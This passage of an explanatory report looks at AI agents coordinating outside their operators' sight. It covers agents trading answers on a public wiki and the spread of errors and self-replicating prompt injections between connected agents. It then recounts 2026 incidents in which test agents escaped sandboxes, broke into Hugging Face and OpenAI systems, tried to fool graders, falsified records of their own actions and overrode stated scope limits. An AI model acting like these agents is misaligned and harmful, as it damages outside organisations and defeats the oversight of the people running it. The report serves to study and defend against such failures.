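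The messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. An agent normally starts a task with no memory of other agents' runs and loses what it has worked out when its own run ends. But a wiki page stays up, so an agent that starts on Friday can use an answer posted on Tuesday by an agent whose run has already ended. Shutting down every agent would leave the pages in place for the next batch.

Lookup tasks need only a simple kind of cooperation. In experiments run by Anthropic, groups of agents searching software for security flaws built tools and learned to specialise, and a flaw that one agent missed did not affect the others' work. Coordination became much harder when agents depended on each other's work, as they do in a large software project. Trading answers is closer to the search for flaws, because an agent can use a correct answer and ignore the rest. The wiki is therefore weak evidence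 that agents could organise a long operation in which every part has to fit.

### The arithmetic of shared discovery

Sharing also changes how much a rare discovery matters. Suppose that 1,000 agents work independently and each has a 0.2% chance of finding a forbidden route, such as a way out of the sandbox. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

On average, about two of the 1,000 agents find the route on their own. If an agent that finds it posts it where all the others read it, all 1,000 have it. At least one agent finds the route in 86% of cases, so sharing raises the average number of agents that have it to about 865.

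The table varies these invented numbers.

| Agents | Chance that one agent finds the route | Chance that at least one does | Average number with the route, no sharing | Average number with the route, full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 18% | 0.2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 86% | 2 | 865 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 18% | 0.2 | 181 |

With sharing, having ten times as many agents increases the number that know the route almost 50 times, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that finds the route and also has more readers. In the last row, a better sandbox makes the route ten times harder to find, which cuts the average under full sharing from 865 to 181. Closing the channel without changing the sandbox cuts it to 2. An operator should do both, but closing the channel has a much larger effect in this example.

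The example exaggerates the danger in some ways. Copies of one model tend to succeed and fail together, so it is less likely that any will succeed where most fail. Not every agent will find the board, and some of what is on it will be wrong. If only half of the agents read it, the average falls to about 430, still more than 200 times the figure without sharing.

Mowshowitz reports a proposal to give agents an official message board where they can talk to each other and to people. Staff could read the board, and agents would have less reason to look for a hidden one. But by the same arithmetic, a forbidden route posted there would reach everyone quickly unless somebody checked messages before they appeared.

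### Could training have passed on the wiki's address?

The data do not explain how so many agents found DSEWiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the site during training, and he asked OpenAI whether this was true.

An agent may have happened upon DSEWiki, copied an answer and received a high score. Reinforcement learning would then have made every step of that attempt more likely, including writing the wiki's address. After many such attempts, the developer could then have started new agents from the updated model, and some would have gone straight to the wiki without receiving a message about it or remembering the earlier runs.

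The timing fits this conjecture, with three weeks of modest activity and then a sudden surge. But the surge could also have come from a larger batch of agents, a new set of questions, or agents finding a board that had gathered enough answers to be useful. The result with Kimi K3 suggests that a model could find this kind of site without special training. If the task was purely an evaluation, the conjecture fails for these runs, because an evaluation does not update the model.

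OpenAI could probably settle the matter. Its logs should show whether agents in June searched for a place to write or entered the address directly. The company could also take saved versions of the model from before and after the surge and ask each, without internet access, to name a suitable site. If only the later version named DSEWiki, training would be the likely reason. In that case deleting the pages would not be enough, because the address would still be stored in the model. OpenAI would have to train the behavior out or go back to an earlier version.

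### Did the agents want to communicate?

Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, said the messages resembled "some sort of underground network, hell-bent on achieving a task or mission". A simpler explanation is that the agents communicated because it helped them score well. If so, the posts do not show that the agents wanted company or had a cause of their own.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The messages were mostly about the questions and how to answer them. Agents called their group a "swarm" in only three posts, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The checker probably rewarded correct answers rather than messages, so communicating would have raised an agent's score only indirectly. However, nobody outside OpenAI appears to have seen how the scoring worked.

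The agents can cause harm without a motive of their own. The administrator of DSEWiki had to delete hundreds of pages, whatever the reason for them. The Wikimedia Foundation believes that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May of a service that answers queries about its data, though nothing suggests that any agent intended this. If the agents were only trying to raise their scores, that is a reason to expect more cases, because any developer creates the same incentive when it scores many copies of a model on overlapping questions and leaves them somewhere to write.

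Motive matters more for predicting what agents will do when sharing brings no reward. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries in Import AI (2026) that agents with their own communication systems could more easily develop misaligned goals. The wiki posts offer little support for this so far. A developer could test the agents' motive by giving each one different questions, so that sharing answers is useless, and checking whether they still look for a place to post. If they stop, the reward is probably enough to explain the posts. If they continue, training has given them a more general habit of seeking each other out, and changing the questions will not remove it.

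## How errors and planted instructions pass between connected agents

The agents on DSEWiki had to find their own meeting place because their operator had not provided one. But most organisations that use several agents connect them on purpose. One agent may look things up, another may plan and a third may place orders, and mistakes can pass between them as easily as correct results.

The simplest connection is a handoff, in which one agent sends its result to the next. Agents can also share a memory of notes and files, so a mistake stored there reaches agents that start work days later. If they share a tool, such as a currency converter, a fault in it gives all of them the same wrong answer. Some agents deal with other organisations' agents, for example when a buyer's agent requests a price from a supplier's agent.

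### One wrong figure in three steps

Suppose a health department has 3,000 oxygen cylinders to divide between two counties in proportion to their hospital beds in use. Each county has 600, so each should get 1,500 cylinders. A retrieval agent looks up the first county in an official table but reads the column for licensed beds, which includes closed wards, and reports 900. A planning agent receives 900 and 600 and allots 1,800 cylinders to the first county and 1,200 to the second. An acting agent books the deliveries, and the second county is left 300 cylinders short.

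Each step would pass an obvious check. The number 900 is in the official table. The planning agent divided correctly, and its total matches the stock. The deliveries match the plan and stay within the acting agent's permissions. The mistake is in what "beds" means, and the retrieval agent did not pass on the column heading that would have revealed it.

Searching the later messages for the number 900 might not reveal the problem either, because the delivery bookings depend on the wrong figure but don't mention beds. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim, even if the agent never repeats it.

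Missing context of this kind often goes unnoticed. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When only part of a message's content was missing, the share was 76.2%, because the rest still read like a normal message.

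Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, suggest checkpoints at which a planning agent accepts another model's output only if it passes certain tests, such as a limit on how uncertain the model may be. That limit would probably miss the bed figure, since the number was plainly on the page. Making the retrieval agent send the source and column heading with every figure would help more, because the planning agent could then compare them with the question.

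### Errors and instructions that copy themselves

An error spreads because other agents need the information that contains it. The bed figure reaches the planning agent because the plan depends on it, and it stops spreading when no other agent needs it. A self-replicating prompt injection is a planted instruction that includes a command for the agent reading it to repeat the instruction in its own output, so it can spread even to agents that have no use for the content.

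Lee and Tiwari demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2024 and called it prompt infection. Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* that it copied itself between agents "much like a computer virus". They also describe a later attack, CORBA, which spreads across networks of different shapes and uses up their computing resources. Both were research demonstrations, which show that such attacks are possible but not how common they are.

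A planted instruction does not always pass intact from one agent to the next. Agents often summarise what they receive, and Sharma and colleagues point out that a summary may drop the instruction by accident or reword it so that a simple filter no longer recognises it. They also warn that if the same instruction reaches both the agent that does the work and the agent that reviews it, the reviewer may approve whatever the first agent produces. Their paper proposes ways to measure these effects but does not establish how large they are.

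Xie and colleagues later tested how much the presentation of a claim matters. They inserted a false claim into an ordinary message in six popular frameworks, software packages for building teams of agents. When they stated the claim plainly, it rarely corrupted the final result, although it did so in 46.7% of runs in one setting. When they disguised it to look credible, it corrupted the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth.

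Checking figures against their sources can catch an accidental error, but a planted instruction may contain no false statement to check, so the operator has to rely more on tight permissions to guard against it.

### The reproduction number

Whether a fault stays small depends on how many further agents each affected agent passes it to. Epidemiologists call the average number of people whom one infected person infects the reproduction number, R. For agents, a simple version is

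R = k × q,

where k is the number of agents that receive each agent's output, and q is the chance that a recipient acts on the fault and passes it on.

Suppose each agent sends its output to four others and q is 0.2. R is then 0.8, so one affected agent leads to an average of 0.8 more, these lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

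If q rises to 0.3, R is 1.2 and each round is larger than the one before. Counting the first agent as round zero, a total of about 32 agents have been affected by the end of the tenth round, and in this model the number keeps growing. The table shows how the result changes with k and q. All of these values are invented.

| Recipients per agent (k) | Chance that each acts on the fault and passes it on (q) | R | Average number affected by the tenth round |
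|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 32 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 292 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

An operator that doubles the number of connections has to halve q to keep R the same. Small changes in q matter most when R is near 1, where a rough estimate is also least useful.

Individual faults vary widely around these averages. With k at 4 and q at 0.3, about 60% of faults still die out on their own if the recipients respond independently, and 24% never get past the first agent's recipients. The average of 32 therefore combines many faults that die out with a few that grow much larger. An operator that has seen several errors disappear harmlessly can't conclude that R is below 1.

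### What the simple model leaves out

The model treats every recipient as new, whereas in a real team the same few agents hear from each other repeatedly. This limits the spread because the fault runs out of new agents to reach, but repetition can also make each agent more likely to accept the claim. If an agent has a 30% chance of adopting a claim from one colleague, and three colleagues independently repeat it, the chance rises to 66%.

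The model leaves out the possibility that an agent may adopt a claim, check it, find out that it is wrong and tell the others. It also doesn't specify whether agents fail independently. If four recipients each have an independent 30% chance of passing on a fault, all four do so in only 0.8% of cases. If they are copies of one AI model and always respond identically, all four do so in 30% of cases. R is 1.2 either way, but the second system is far more likely to have all of its agents fail at once.

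Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, add correction to the model and run a small test with real agents. They connected six copies of grok-4.3 in three different networks, where each agent had two, four or five neighbours, and tracked a false claim from one agent on 36 made-up tasks. In all three networks, neighbours adopted the claim a third of the time. The first agent therefore passed it to an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 others, as k × q predicts when k is the number of neighbours and q, the adoption rate, is one third.

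The claim did not keep spreading, however. When the researchers let the spread run its course on 12 of the tasks, the claim reached an average of one of the five other agents in the network where each agent had two neighbours, and about 1.7 in the other two networks. When every agent was connected to every other, the final number affected was about the same as after the first step, which suggests that the claim hardly spread after that. Six agents are too few to show what happens when R is above 1 in a large network. The averages also don't show whether the agents fell for different claims or the same ones.

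A low R can also be falsely reassuring. In the oxygen example, each agent passes its output to only one other, so k is 1 and R can't exceed 1. But if each handoff has a 90% chance of passing on the wrong figure, the figure has an 81% chance of reaching the agent that books the deliveries. R measures how many agents a fault reaches, but the operator of a short chain needs to know whether it reaches the agent that can do damage.

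### How a false claim moved through small teams

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues measured how far a false claim spreads when the first agent already accepts it. They used the same six frameworks, with teams of three or four agents in roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. In one agent's basic instructions, they planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent eventually adopted the claim in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth. The teams included reviewers, so giving an agent that role was not enough to stop the error.

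Placing the error in the basic instructions probably made the result worse. Models generally give those instructions more authority than messages from other agents, and plain claims in ordinary messages did much less damage in the same frameworks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens after an agent accepts an error than of how easily it accepts one.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. Two of the frameworks use a star layout, in which workers communicate only with a manager. An error that started with the manager reached the whole team every time. An error that started with a worker had to get past the manager first, and average infection rates were only 9.7% and 15.9%. The manager is therefore the obvious place for the most careful checks.

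Correction gets harder as other work builds on the error. When the researchers intervened at the second step, the false claim had contaminated an average of 1.0 rounds of work, compared with 3.9 when they intervened at the sixth. Part of this increase comes from waiting longer, so it does not prove that agents resist correction. But someone still has to find and redo the contaminated work.

To explain these patterns, the paper represents a team as a dependency graph, a map of which agents read which others' output. In each round, an agent that holds the claim may drop it, with chance δ. Each colleague that holds the claim may also pass it to an agent that reads its output, with chance β. When few agents hold the claim, it tends to grow if

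β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is a number that describes how strongly the connections feed back into each other (in mathematical terms, the largest eigenvalue of the graph). For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. For a star with one manager and four workers, it is 2.

The researchers fitted the model to tests in which a meaningless codeword passed between five agents. In the fully connected team, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, so the rule correctly predicted growth. But a one-way chain has no feedback, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts no growth, even though the codeword reached 92% of the agents. Like R, the rule misses spread along short chains, and Xie and colleagues call it a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. The very low values of δ should also be interpreted with caution, because a codeword makes no claim that an agent could find false.

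### The "blind trust" test

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a case where a better model caught fewer of the other agents' mistakes. Their method introduces 15 kinds of fault into teams of agents and measures robustness as the share of tasks a team could solve before the fault that it can still solve afterwards.

One of the teams, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables. One agent proposes an answer, another judges it, and others correct any mistake the judge finds. For the blind trust test, the researchers instructed the judge to accept the first agent's output without checking it, then inserted errors into that output.

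Without any fault, GPT-5 answered about 348 of 400 questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3 about 313. With the fault, GPT-5 still got about 22 of its 348 right (6.32% robustness), and DeepSeek-V3 about 221 of its 313 (70.61%). GPT-5 usually followed the instruction to trust, while DeepSeek-V3 often disregarded it and challenged the errors.

The researchers ordered the judge to trust the other agents, so the result does not show that GPT-5 is more trusting by nature. In a different team, with no such order, GPT-5 coped better with invented facts than DeepSeek-V3, scoring 45.34% against 23.29%. Disobedience is not a good safety feature either, since a model that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one. The practical danger is a carelessly written prompt. An operator who tells an agent to treat another agent's data as verified, perhaps to save time, may remove the only check in the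 system, and a more obedient model will follow that instruction more reliably.

### Layouts and checks that damp errors

Connections can also help agents correct each other. When faults made a team's plan unworkable, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT, whose agents work in a fixed sequence, kept as little as 44%. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's loop of criticism and correction. The kind of task may also explain part of the gap, because Table-Critic answered questions about tables and MetaGPT wrote programs.

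Zhou and colleagues made a better comparison by running matched tasks in different layouts. Teams with a flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs despite faults in their messages, compared with 3.3% for teams that worked in sequence and 3.2% for hierarchical teams. In a matched set of runs, switching to the flat layout fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while changing the model fixed less than 5%.

The flat layout's advantage came almost entirely from the stage when agents handed evidence to the agent that would check it or make the decision. If a message went missing there, the receiving agent could often get the evidence by another route. At earlier stages, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. A second route also fails if the same fault affects it, so asking two agents that both read the wrong column would not have saved the oxygen plan. These faults were lost or damaged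 messages, but a flat layout that helps agents recover missing evidence may also help a convincing false claim reach more of them.

Niu and colleagues model this trade-off mathematically. Suppose each agent is right 65% of the time, makes its mistakes independently of the others and takes a majority vote among its neighbours' answers and its own. It then needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. In their example network of 32 agents, if agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, R stays below 1 as long as each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours. If they adopt two thirds, no network is both accurate enough and safe from growing errors. Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so real agents would gain less from voting than this calculation suggests.

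In the same model, adding recipients leaves R unchanged if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among them, because each connection becomes weaker. An operator that adds connections should therefore find out whether agents will send more messages in total or divide the same number among more recipients.

A central agent can also catch errors, although it is dangerous when it adopts one itself. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this by giving the central agent a chance of catching each worker's mistake, and assumes that the mistakes are independent. If five workers each have a 5% chance of error, and any uncaught mistake ruins the result, the team fails 23% of the time without a check. If the central agent catches three quarters of the mistakes, the failure rate falls to 6%. These percentages are again invented, and the calculation assumes that the central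 agent makes no mistakes of its own.

A defence against planted errors has to block false messages as well as detect them. Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with what the agents have already confirmed, and sends false ones back for correction. It kept the final result free of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. When the researchers removed the step that blocks and returns bad messages, the figure fell to 3%, about the same as with no defence. For each clean result, the strictest version processed about 4.5 times as much text as self-review did.

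Language models may still be better than older kinds of agent in this respect. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compared the two in groups where some members were faulty and found the language-model agents more reliable across several network shapes. This suggests that their ability to assess what they receive has some value, but it does not show that they are reliable enough for a particular job.

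### From test teams to deployed systems

The mechanisms in these experiments probably carry over to deployed systems. Whatever the task, an agent that relies on another's output will inherit some of its mistakes, an error at a central agent will reach more agents than an error at a peripheral one, and a second, independent way to get the evidence will help when the first fails.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over to deployed systems. Most of the test teams had between three and six agents working on short questions with known answers, and researchers chose the errors and where to put them. A deployed system may have better logs, stricter permissions and people who approve important actions. It may also have more agents, older shared files and questions whose correct answers nobody knows, which make errors harder to find. The tests could therefore understate the danger as well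 as overstate it.

Some figures also change meaning as other papers repeat them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports factors of about 4 to 17 for the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, and defines a separate factor for the error rate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites error amplification factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. Readers could easily take these to mean that teams make 17 or four times as many errors as a single agent.

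Agent teams also fail often without anyone planting a fault. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises a study of more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. Between 41% and 87% of attempts failed. The most common problem was agents repeating completed steps. Missing, incomplete or incorrect checking accounted for about 17% of the problems. A high failure rate is therefore not by itself evidence that errors are spreading between agents, and many of these failures stop the work before it can harm anyone.

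An operator could measure q for its own system by planting a harmless wrong figure in a test copy and counting how many direct recipients rely on it and pass it on. It could repeat this with different kinds of claim, and get k from message logs. The estimate would apply only to that combination of models, instructions and connections, so the operator would have to repeat the test after a major update.

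This works only while one organisation controls all of the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish such systems from shared platforms with agreed rules and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. When agents operate across organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover. A company can count the outside agents it sends a price to, but it usually can't see how many others they pass it to or whether anyone checks it. It could ask its partners to send corrections as well as data, and it can compare important incoming figures with a source that does not depend on the same agents.

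## How agents in tests broke into outside organisations in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks but had not assigned them this target, and it says the wiki episode is unrelated. The attack therefore shows that agents can coordinate an intrusion into an outside company, but it is not an example of an intrusion that grew out of data retrieval.

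### A security test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working break-in. To pass, an agent must obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Its instructions limit it to the flaw named in the task. OpenAI ran the test without the filters its products use to block hacking, to measure the most its models could do.

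OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet and apart from the others. Some had budgets that let them run for days. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the attack and found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

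ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks had no proper solution, because the named flaw gave no access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 tasks, or 22% of the total. If both figures are right, models have passed some tasks that have no proper solution, presumably by other routes.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Both findings fit the scoring problem that affects lookup agents, in which an agent may get no credit for stopping to report that a task is impossible.

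### From a message board to an attack

On 8 July some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a server that supplied them with software packages. Agents had done the same on an earlier version of the server until 6 July, when OpenAI replaced it and erased the messages. Three hours after the first message on the new server, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

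Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But they were reluctant to submit these answers. They had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would read the record of each attempt and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected. They tried to swap their target programs for easier ones, alter the records of their own actions and tamper with the grading.

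The agents' organisation was more elaborate than anything on the German wiki. One agent took over another's notes and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Investigators picked 30 runs at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Agents used commands such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared equipment, with mixed results. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some agents risked their own runs on experiments whose results only the rest of the group could use, though many of these agents had concluded that their own tasks were already lost.

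This is much better evidence than the wiki that agents can organise a long operation in which one agent's work depends on another's. But Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project to look for datasets or records of other runs that could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of several Hugging Face users exposed on the public web and posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined exposed credentials with security flaws they had discovered to get into the company's production systems.

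The first success led other agents to join the attack. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% that day. When every agent reads a board, k, the number of recipients in the formula for the reproduction number, equals the total number of agents on it.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. All 11 agents that the investigators' software ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by then, but the remaining agents continued the attack for another day. They joined Hugging Face's private network and downloaded source code before the company cut them off on 13 July.

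### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these machines to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code storage and internal messaging. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets. They changed one private repository, but the change never went into a release.

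Hugging Face's reconstructed timeline contains roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. That period is longer than the break-in itself, probably because it includes the preparation.

OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data. The agents used a server that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company, as a staging post, but Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents came close to accessing operational technology.

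The attack also failed to achieve its purpose. The agents that looked for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and their target programs found none, and by 13 July the group had no general way to fool the scorer.

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. The company treats this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of servers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In one of that day's runs, agents using a different research model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Like the pages on the wiki, the keys and code remained after the runs that produced them had ended.

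### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues used software to classify, by purpose, the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have more than one purpose.

| Purpose found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
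| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the software assigned each agent a single main purpose, it was to understand or obtain the scorer for about 60% of agents, and to get solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

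The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the same datasets might have held both kinds of material. The investigators found the two purposes hard to separate and had no time to check the classifications carefully. The investigators' account is still better supported, because many agents were already very confident that their task had no solution.

If the agents wanted solutions, test designers could remove their reason to break in by keeping solutions out of reach. If they wanted to learn about the scorer, a stricter check might just give them something else to attack. In this case, the agents broke into another company's systems rather than stop cheating because they expected a check for cheating.

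Most of the evidence in this case suggests that the agents disregarded a limit they had recognised. Their instructions restricted them to one flaw, and one agent wrote that it had permission to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the Medicare portal case, it remains unclear whether the overstepping happened because nobody had stated the limits.

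Some agents held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board about emailing a real researcher for access to a dataset, then dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried.

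Agents often wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective", and the investigators did not notice agents free-riding on the work of others. This cooperation went beyond trading answers for a better score. OpenAI says that it trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, where helping other agents is rewarded, and that the habit carried over to unapproved channels. If this explanation is right, removing the immediate reward for sharing might not end the cooperation.

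At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data were clearly interested in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% falsified small parts of it, apparently as tests. Their written reasoning was almost always about fooling an imagined scorer, rarely people. But a few agents gave malicious changes on Hugging Face innocent-looking descriptions that could have misled the company's staff.

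### How the investigators worked, and what limited them

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Three people could not read that much in six days, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an attempted change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not notice their analysis agents lying,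 but they weren't confident that they would have noticed it.

OpenAI also set some of the investigation's limits. It chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not query the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including for its own researchers. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's own report does discuss training. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate that report's key findings, but it was still reporting on its own failure.

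### Cheating on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking

OpenAI searched its earlier training runs and found similar behaviour in ordinary tasks. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May an agent that needed a protein database file left a note on the same server asking others to upload the file. In another run, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test social media site that offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. OpenAI says that training rewarded the model in cases like this one.

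The findings about the spreadsheet and the protein file worried Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation, Palisade Research, studies what AI agents can do and what motivates them. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), he compares the agents to a pupil who cheats in every class, not just computer class. He finds this more concerning because it suggests a deeper cause than a task that rewards hacking.

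Ladish is right that an agent can look for a forbidden route even when its task doesn't involve hacking. IST describes another OpenAI model that had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so it could post on a public site instead.

These examples don't show how common such incidents are, because OpenAI found many of them by searching for misconduct. They also don't show that an agent on an ordinary task would start anything as large as the July attack, which depended on hacking skill, long running times and many other agents with unsolvable tasks. The closest case came on 26 May, when agents used exposed credentials to create a repository and an internet relay on Hugging Face, apparently while looking for a particular file. OpenAI says this happened in an unrelated research job and that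 it has no evidence of a link to the July attack.

Data retrieval may still be indirectly connected to the July attack. The spreadsheet and protein tasks were partly retrieval tasks, since each agent needed material it could not reach. The request for the protein file was the first post on the original message board, and OpenAI trained the research model while that board existed. The model could have picked up the habit of leaving messages during file-fetching tasks and then used it in the security test. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the model's training runs, which fits this explanation, but the company has not shown which tasks led to the habit.

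### Other break-ins during tests

The disclosure led other developers to check their records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have accessed the internet and found three incidents involving three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The partner, Irregular, also reported a break-in by an OpenAI model, which OpenAI (2026) describes in a separate notice.

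The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that some of them took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the tests (about 8%).

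The table compares these cases. The descriptions of the harm in Anthropic's cases draw partly on GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

| Case | Task | Problem with the test | What the agents did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, three incidents | Find a flag in a simulated environment | The internet was live, although the instructions said there was no access | Took data from a business, published malicious software and broke into a company network | Deleted records at one business; the software ran on 15 real systems |
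| OpenAI model tested by Irregular | Find hidden information in a simulated environment | The same error, and the fictional target shared its name with a real website | Broke into the website, then found and used credentials for it | No known effect beyond the site's own data |
| AISI, Mythos 5, 17 actions | Break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag | No rules on how to use the internet | In the most serious case, tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer | None known; the maintainer rejected the code |
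| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 actions | The same | The same | Reused an exposed credential, opened accounts with outside services and put attack files online | None known |

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Similar incidents involved Google's Gemini, at three companies, and a model from Meta.

Confusion about what was real explains much of the models' behaviour in the tests at Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so a real website looked like part of the exercise. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain because, according to IST, it wrote before publishing its software that doing so on the real internet would be an actual attack and was "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that its surroundings were staged and went ahead. It may have made an honest mistake, or it may have reached that conclusion because it was convenient.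 A test can't show which if the agent has to guess whether its victims are real.

AISI's agents had clearer information, as their instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But the institute had also switched off some safeguards and had not told the agents what they could not do online. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute identified these as two of five possible contributing factors. AISI admitted that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", as quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The attempts failed, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

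In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that an agent running another company's model had left publicly accessible. An agent that oversteps can therefore help another, even if the two run on different models and never exchange messages.

IST asks whether incidents at two leading companies mean that their models have crossed the same capability threshold. Irregular's tests are weak evidence for this, because the same faulty environment affected both companies. In August, before METR's findings and the wiki posts became public, IST rated the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents at level 2 on its scale of warning signs. The later evidence of concealment is the main reason to rate the year as a whole higher.

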